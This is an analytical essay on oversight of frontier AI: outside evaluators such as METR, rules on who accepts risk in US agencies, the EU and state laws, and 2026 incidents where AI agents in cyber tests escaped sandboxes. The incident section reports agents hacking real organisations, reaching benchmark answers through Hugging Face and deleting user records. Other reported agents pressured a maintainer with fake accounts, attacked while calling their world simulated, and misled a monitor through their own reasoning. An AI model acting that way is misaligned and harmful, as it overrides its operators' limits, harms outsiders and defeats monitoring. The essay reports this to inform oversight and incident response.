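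METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could include its main conclusions about risk, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing, but they still had to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

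In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks and named METR as an example of such a team. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not other developers followed, and in mid-October the company announced employee-level access for METR.

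### Is METR a real check?

The pseudonymous writer SE Gyges thinks the comparison with bank supervisors is absurd, and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR says some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside.

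METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to its president and co-wrote the pilot risk report. Gyges suspects the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

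METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's involvement, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

METR told readers in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November that the models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had said they had not crossed. It disclosed that a member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. A reviewer can also be useful without any power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth security incident, which its own search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

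None of this answers the objection about authority. METR's present staff have shown that they are willing to criticise Anthropic, but that willingness does not give them the means to stop it. Gyges is right that Amodei's comparison with banking claims too much, because a bank supervisor has legal authority. An embedded evaluator is closer to an outside inspector invited in by a landlord, who may still let the flat whatever the inspector finds.

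Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game the benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can.

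Publication would let competitors copy safety methods that work, the details of which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. It would bring in scientists who have less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees do. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, which bears on Gyges's complaint. Someone who suspects METR of going easy on its friends could check its reasoning rather than infer bias from its friendships.

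Anthropic's reply is in effect the reason it gave for the November redactions. Details of how it trains models faster would help others do the same, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should hesitate to publish them. This is a serious point, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is behind a given redaction. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, and that METR withheld the prompts and code it used in one of its own investigations.

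When evidence is too sensitive to publish, Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator with no ties to METR. If both evaluators reached the same conclusion separately, readers would have to rely less on either one's judgement. The drawback is that one more group would know the secrets, but that seems minor compared with the 11 weeks of access Anthropic has already given.

### Who accepts the risk

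METR may agree that a risk is low, but only Anthropic can accept that risk, because it decides whether to train or release the model. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the evidence and any feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. They did not need either body's consent. Staff who suspected a breach of the policy could report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

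The Stress-Testing Team, by contrast, reviews the full text of a risk report and challenges its argument, as METR does from outside. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by November 2026. The August report lists changes to how Anthropic governs and reviews these reports, and it describes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model internally. This timing matters because a model can do harm inside the company long before any public launch.

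*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an accusation by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety, that the policy's third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic holds that a safety-minded company has more influence at the frontier, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind competitors that might be less careful.

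That defence is partly convincing, but the change makes the quality of a risk report matter much less. If Anthropic were committed to stopping whenever it lacked enough assurance, a weak argument would be a reason to halt, and a reviewer who exposed the weakness would have influence even without a veto. Without that commitment, Anthropic may carry on even if METR finds its argument inadequate. Anthropic could restore some of that influence without promising to stop for every criticism. It could say in advance which rating would halt training or release, and require the executives who accept the risk to answer METR's objections in public before they proceed.

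## Government rules on who may accept risk

Anthropic wrote the policy that names who accepts its risks, and it can rewrite that policy. Governments can limit this choice. The White House has done so for US federal agencies, where a named official must sign to accept the risk of certain AI systems. The European Union's rules for companies leave the decision with the developer, but the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or restrict sales of its model.

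### What US agencies must do before launch

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies how to manage AI. Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, contains OMB's instructions and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. It covers agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems, and gives the public no new rights. It was still in force in autumn 2026, when agencies were basing their own policies on it.

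The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

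Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. Before launch, the agency tests the system in a way that reflects real-world use. If the agency bought the system and cannot see inside it, staff can send it queries and study the answers. The agency also writes an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process and describes the data, the costs and the possible harm to privacy and civil rights. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep people in charge of it, take feedback from the public, and offer a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

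Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. Suppose a benefits office wants a model to pick out suspicious claims, and the reviewer notices that the testers used only forms completed in English. If the official signs anyway and Spanish speakers lose their payments, the file will show who knew about the problem and approved the system. Accepting a risk does not reduce harm, and for that reason Ziosi and colleagues leave acceptance out of their definition of risk mitigation.

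In M-25-21, Vought wants agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose people who answer for the results of the work. These officials understand the work, but they may also most want the project to succeed. The reviewer can object but has no veto. The memo also doesn't limit how much residual risk an official may accept, so the agency has to set its own risk tolerance.

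### Waivers and the duty to stop

A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if, after a written risk assessment, the officer concludes that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency also publishes a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency should still follow the practices where it can.

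Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that fell short and had no waiver or exemption. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment.

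The duty had less effect at other agencies. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor replied to the reporters. Homeland Security agents were using an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

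### Why agencies rarely need a waiver

The table shows the uses that agencies reported in their 2025 inventories. The figures come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds OMB's public data. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
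| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

VA and Health and Human Services both do a lot of medical work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 166 health and medical uses at VA and 89 at Health and Human Services. Differences in what the systems do may explain some of the gap between 215 and 2, but the gap seems too large for them to explain all of it.

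Agencies left the answer for each required safeguard blank on about 71% of their 445 high-impact entries. They reported a completed independent review for 37 uses and an established appeal process for 16. Agencies may have done some of this work without reporting it, and many of the systems were not yet in use. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Both counts probably predate an update in which VA filled in the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

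OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report their waivers. FedScoop found very few waivers. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver.

Agencies can avoid the seven practices more easily by deciding that a use is not high-impact than by using a waiver. A waiver needs a risk assessment and a new certificate every year, while reclassifying a use takes a written explanation and a public summary. Once a use is reclassified, the practices no longer apply unless the chief AI officer reopens the matter. Agencies reclassified 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

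Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Most uses that Brookings could match kept their status, and eight were upgraded. Still, Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the analysis, calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine.

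*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports on advice that the government's personnel office, OPM, issued in August 2026. OPM said that AI that helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, although hiring is on OMB's list. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate basis for the decision.

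That may be true of the applicants whose files the official reads. But if a model ranks 1,000 people and the official studies only the top 50, the model has in practice rejected the other 950. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, similarly objects that AI summaries and recommendations can weigh heavily on a hiring decision and still escape the required safeguards. OPM reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit them from using a tool.

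Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory months late and, FedScoop reported in July, downgraded a few high-impact uses, including an identity tool for travellers, whose downgrade it did not justify. A new departmental directive took effect in September. It lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper mass surveillance, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that a rule that includes a way to suspend it is not a rule, and complained that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

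The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and with government-wide policy, so the officer should not be able to use a waiver to avoid M-25-21's yearly renewals and reports to OMB. The department's own prohibitions have less protection, because the person who enforces them can also lift them.

### Acceptable risk under Article 9

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. The provider must reduce the risks until it can judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable. It tests the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. It must also try to remove risks through design first, as Guide 51 recommends.

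Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets no figure for acceptable risk and does not specify who in the company must approve it. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also checks its own compliance. A lender could therefore set a lax limit and meet it, although it would have to document its reasoning and a regulator could later challenge the limit.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

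### The Code of Practice and the safety margin

Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. They can show compliance by following the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which included every frontier model at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

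A company that signs must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as a level of dangerous ability that the model must not reach. It then compares the model with these criteria, leaving a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risks before it continues to develop, release or use the model. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on sale.

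The margin allows for ways an assessment could be too optimistic. Suppose a developer decides that its safeguards are adequate only for models that can complete less than 40% of a set of expert virology tasks. Its new model completes 33%, so without a margin the developer would release it with those safeguards. But the measurement could be off by three points, and users of earlier models found prompts and tools after release that raised those models' scores by up to eight points. The new model's real ability could therefore reach 44%. The developer needs a margin of 11 points, so it should add safeguards to any model that scores 29% or more, including this one.

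A wide margin also holds back harmless models, so the developer has to justify its size. Developers sometimes leave the margin out, as xAI did with Grok 4.1 and Anthropic did with its research speed-up. xAI has signed the safety chapter, but outsiders cannot check the margin in its current framework without a numerical limit.

Companies also rarely explain how they combine separate risks into one decision. Suppose a developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for each of four disasters: a biological attack, a major cyberattack, a loss of control over AI and mass manipulation. If the four are independent, the yearly chance of at least one is about 1 in 250. If ten developers use the same limits, it is about 1 in 25, even though each can truthfully report meeting all its criteria.

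The code calls for a judgement of the overall risk, which addresses the first part of this problem, but only within one company. Risks are even harder to add up when they are rated in words. Anthropic rated the risks from both misalignment and automated research "low" in August 2026, and there is no agreed way to combine two "low" ratings. Ziosi and colleagues list deciding which risks to accept as an open problem in frontier AI.

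### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer first decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission does not license models, but it can dispute the developer's decision and, unlike METR, can act if the developer ignores its objections.

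The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers may not apply to these incidents. The code asks its signatories to assess risks during development, but it is voluntary.

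### State laws and the bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to disclose more, but the main duties in their laws do not include getting state permission to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. According to the trade publication The Paypers, the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

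Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could catch a lapse like the gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which incident reporting might miss because a safeguard can be off without anyone being hurt.

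Three proposals from members of Congress would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
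- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A rule that lets a regulator block a model's release could work quite differently in practice from one that requires the developer to get approval first. If an understaffed regulator does not finish its review, the developer can release the model under the first rule but not under the second.

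### Company or regulator

Developers have a good claim to decide whether to accept a risk, because they know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering within days of releasing it. If every new version of ChatGPT had needed a licence, OpenAI might have needed official approval for the fix as well as for the original update.

Regulators would also struggle to find the staff. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Several agencies could not finish the paperwork on their own systems within a year. An office that does not understand a model will probably either accept whatever the developer submits or refuse too much. Refusing is often safer for a regulator's career, because voters tend to blame officials for approving a product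 that causes a disaster and seldom for delaying a useful one.

The developer earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk, and it also has rivals. Anthropic's argument against one company stopping on its own is much weaker if a regulator can stop every company at once. Only someone outside the companies can notice that ten risks, each acceptable on its own, add up to one that the public might not accept.

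Supporters of licensing often point to aviation, where a regulator must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can enter passenger service. The manufacturer does most of the testing, and in the United States its employees do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which US regulators certified in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. But regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash, and the US regulator kept it grounded for 20 months, so Boeing could not decide for itself when the aircraft was safe enough to return.

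An AI regulator would lack the decades of accident records and the detailed engineering standards that aviation regulators have, so its early decisions would rest largely on judgement. Developers' decisions now also rest largely on judgement, and developers have a commercial interest in selling their products that a regulator would not have.

It seems best to divide the work between the developer and the regulator. The developer could accept the risk first, with a named executive's signature and the reviewers' objections on file, as M-25-21 requires of agencies. The regulator would set the upper limit and could stop a release that exceeded it. California already has the power to stop driverless cars, which is how it could order Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. The regulator should also decide which systems the rules cover. US agencies decide that for themselves, and they have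 removed far more uses from the high-impact category than they have sought waivers for.

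## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

An official or executive can accept a risk only if someone has noticed it. In the summer of 2026, AI developers and testers found that their own tests had harmed outsiders or come close to doing so. The tests measured how well models could break into computers, to help decide what safeguards the models needed, but some of the models attacked real organisations unconnected to the tests.

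Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret data, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, to find out what it could do without them. The safety of outsiders then depends on the test environment containing the model and on the model not attacking systems outside the test.

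### What the agents did

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) notes that the models were looking for the solutions to the benchmark they were taking. If nobody reads the transcript, an agent that gets the answers this way receives a higher score.

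Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The trade publication Information Age reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, where it eventually found four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew the models were connected.

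- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it before the registry removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
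- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the episode, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up eight times. A fault in the test software kept it running, and it broke into an outsider's systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge across seven models. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake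 accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

Nine in 43 is about 21%, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second tester described further cases on the day AISI published its report.

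Developers had some warning. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

### The search for missed cases

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, it used an AI agent for the search and found three incidents within a day. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also came from connected environments. Anthropic discovered these in August, and they included the fourth incident. The first search partly depended on correctly identifying which tests were connected, and the original problem had been a false belief about this.

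The second search relied on fewer assumptions and covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak check on the method. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude may also judge some transcripts poorly. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 incident through one of its regular monitors, which also relies on a Claude model, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning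 removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

AISI had also scanned around 40,000 of its own old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

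### How long affected people waited

The table compares how long it took affected parties to hear about seven of the incidents. Anthropic's first three share one row. The Medicare dates come from Information Age, and the police tip dates come from Fortune and The Business Times.

| Incident | When it happened | When those affected heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | By 4 August (GitHub, the site the agents used) | At most 10 days |
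| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | September | About two months |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | September | About three months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 27 July | Up to three or four months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August or early September | At least six months |

Anthropic tried to contact the first three organisations three days after it identified the incidents, but by 30 July it had reached only two of them. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic identified the incidents, while nobody was looking for them. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone monitoring them to intervene. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. A legal deadline for reporting incidents does little good until someone detects an incident.

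AISI was faster because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

Quick disclosure reduces accuracy. On 30 July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that its targets were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Anthropic was right to tell the victims quickly, but it could have waited to explain the models' behaviour until it had done the analysis.

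OpenAI still faces questions about its own disclosure. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 1 October.

### From an incident to a regression test

After an incident, an organisation should contain the damage, notify those affected and find the cause. It should then reproduce the failure safely, turn it into a regression test and keep some versions of the test out of training. Finally, it should add the risk to its map and reconsider the rule under which it accepted the risk.

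**Containment.** Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company added before restarting them. A new monitor blocks an agent's attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of pre-release models with reduced safeguards must now seal their test environments by default, check the seal before each evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. Anthropic also wants prompts to include "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence was false in July and gave the models a reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

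In October, after the cases involving government websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI will still allow access where someone justifies it. Anthropic's rule is safer while live monitoring is new, but AISI's is probably better in the long run, because customers will use these models on the real internet and testers who never allow access learn less about how the models behave there.

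**Cause.** The misconfiguration let Anthropic's agents reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, but assumed that it had permission. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcripts from chosen points, with and without altered evidence. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's site in 69% of the unaltered replays, and in 67% of those where it was shown a record that the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of that was only reading. A clear instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

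Mythos 5 was harder to stop. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. A benchmark that only measures a model's answers about what it ought to do would therefore have missed this failure. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked when they said an attack would cause harm.

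Anthropic found no single cause in training for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. But it now says it was a mistake to remove exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for example by admitting that a task is impossible. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these exercises and one without, and chose the one without, which staff found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the normal variation between training runs.

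OpenAI made a similar choice when it launched its flattering GPT-4o update. Both companies gave more weight to how much people liked a model than to a weak warning sign. Anthropic's warning was a small drop in a score, which is easy to dismiss if nobody has said in advance how large a drop would matter.

METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, and both Anthropic and AISI have arranged to involve it in reviewing their incidents.

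**Reproduction.** Testers can repeat an attack without endangering anyone by having a second language model simulate the internet. The model under test issues commands as usual, and the simulator generates plausible replies. Anthropic built three scenarios this way and has made them a standard part of its pre-release tests. The first is a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within its stated limits, the second is a task that the model cannot finish without going outside its test environment, and the third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The table shows how often four of the models behaved badly.

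| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the test environment more often. The zeros in the last column would mean little if no model ever failed that test, so Anthropic also ran it on a model it had deliberately trained on tasks that could be cheated. That model attacked in 38% of runs.

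The percentages for the hacking exercise probably overstate how often such behaviour occurs in real use, because the software running the test is designed to provoke it. The comparison between models is more useful, though with 150 runs the difference between 31% and 33% could easily be due to chance.

Before July, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It had also treated test environments as fairly safe because everything inside them was fictional. It now wants these environments to meet the same security standard as any other system in which its models run. OpenAI says its safeguards for models with the most dangerous hacking abilities now have to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by criminals.

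AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Its report does not name who made the judgment or who was responsible for revisiting it. It would have helped to accept the risk only for models up to a certain level of ability, because AISI would then have had to make a new decision for any stronger model.

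The next table shows which of these steps the three organisations have documented.

| Step | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a pause for work that did not meet new safeguards |
| Notify | Yes, with dates for the first three incidents | Yes | Hugging Face publicly in July; Medicare about three months late |
| Find the cause | Partly: the misconfiguration, but no single cause in training | Partly: open internet, faulty prompts and an outdated judgement | Partly: the software flaw behind the Hugging Face attack |
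| Reproduce safely | Yes | Yes | Partly: a decoy test related to the Hugging Face incident |
| Regression test | Yes: three scenarios | Yes: 100 scenarios | Yes: new alignment tests before internal use |
| Held-out versions | Yes, for biased reasoning | Partly: it writes its own scenarios | Yes: some tests that it built after training |
| Add to the map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revise the acceptance rule | Partly: stricter test conditions, but no pass mark | Partly: access needs a reason, but no named risk owner | Partly: failing a test can block internal use |

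Most importantly, Anthropic called the newer models' rates concerning in its September assessment but did not say what rate would stop it from releasing a model. By then, Mythos 5.1, which had a rate of 33%, had been available to approved partners for a week. A regression test without a pass mark can show that an old failure has returned, but it doesn't help decide whether to release the model.

### Whether a model merely learns the test

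A developer that has turned an incident into a test may be tempted to train its next model on that test, but the model could then learn to behave well only in that scenario. Suppose a developer writes 100 versions of the hacking exercise and trains the model on 80 of them. If the model then fails one of those 80 and six of the 20 held-out versions, the developer should worry about the 30% failure rate on the held-out versions rather than the 7% rate overall.

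The simplest way to answer the objection is therefore for the developer to hold out some versions and report their results separately. The held-out versions should also differ from the others in more than names and dates. OpenAI does something similar when it tests whether a model can be tricked into giving forbidden help. Half of the prompts in each fixed test come from an attacking program that OpenAI did not use to produce training data.

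There is also evidence that models can improve without practising the test. On Anthropic's scale for biased reasoning, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the two newer models, so it is very unlikely to have trained them to pass this test. In a separate experiment, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 more of the exercises about respecting boundaries, and the copy averaged 2.8. Those exercises taught the general lesson that stopping can be the right answer, and the benefit carried over to different scenarios.

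These replies do not cover models that recognise a test without having practised it. A model may behave better when it suspects that its alignment is being tested, but it may also attack more freely when it works out that its environment is simulated, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their replays of the incident, may have done better partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this when it attacked real people.

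Tests by outsiders help because the developer has less chance to train for them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many serious flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol in simulated hacking exercises. Both results may be correct, since ordinary coding offers fewer openings for such attacks than a hacking contest, but a customer who read only OpenAI's figures would not have known about AISI's result. Astra was also so aware of simulations that AISI left it out of part of its October study.

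However, outside testers need access, and developers can refuse it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not let AISI test the company's next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, although it reportedly let similar US organisations do so. AISI included the model in its October study, but the model was already in use by then.

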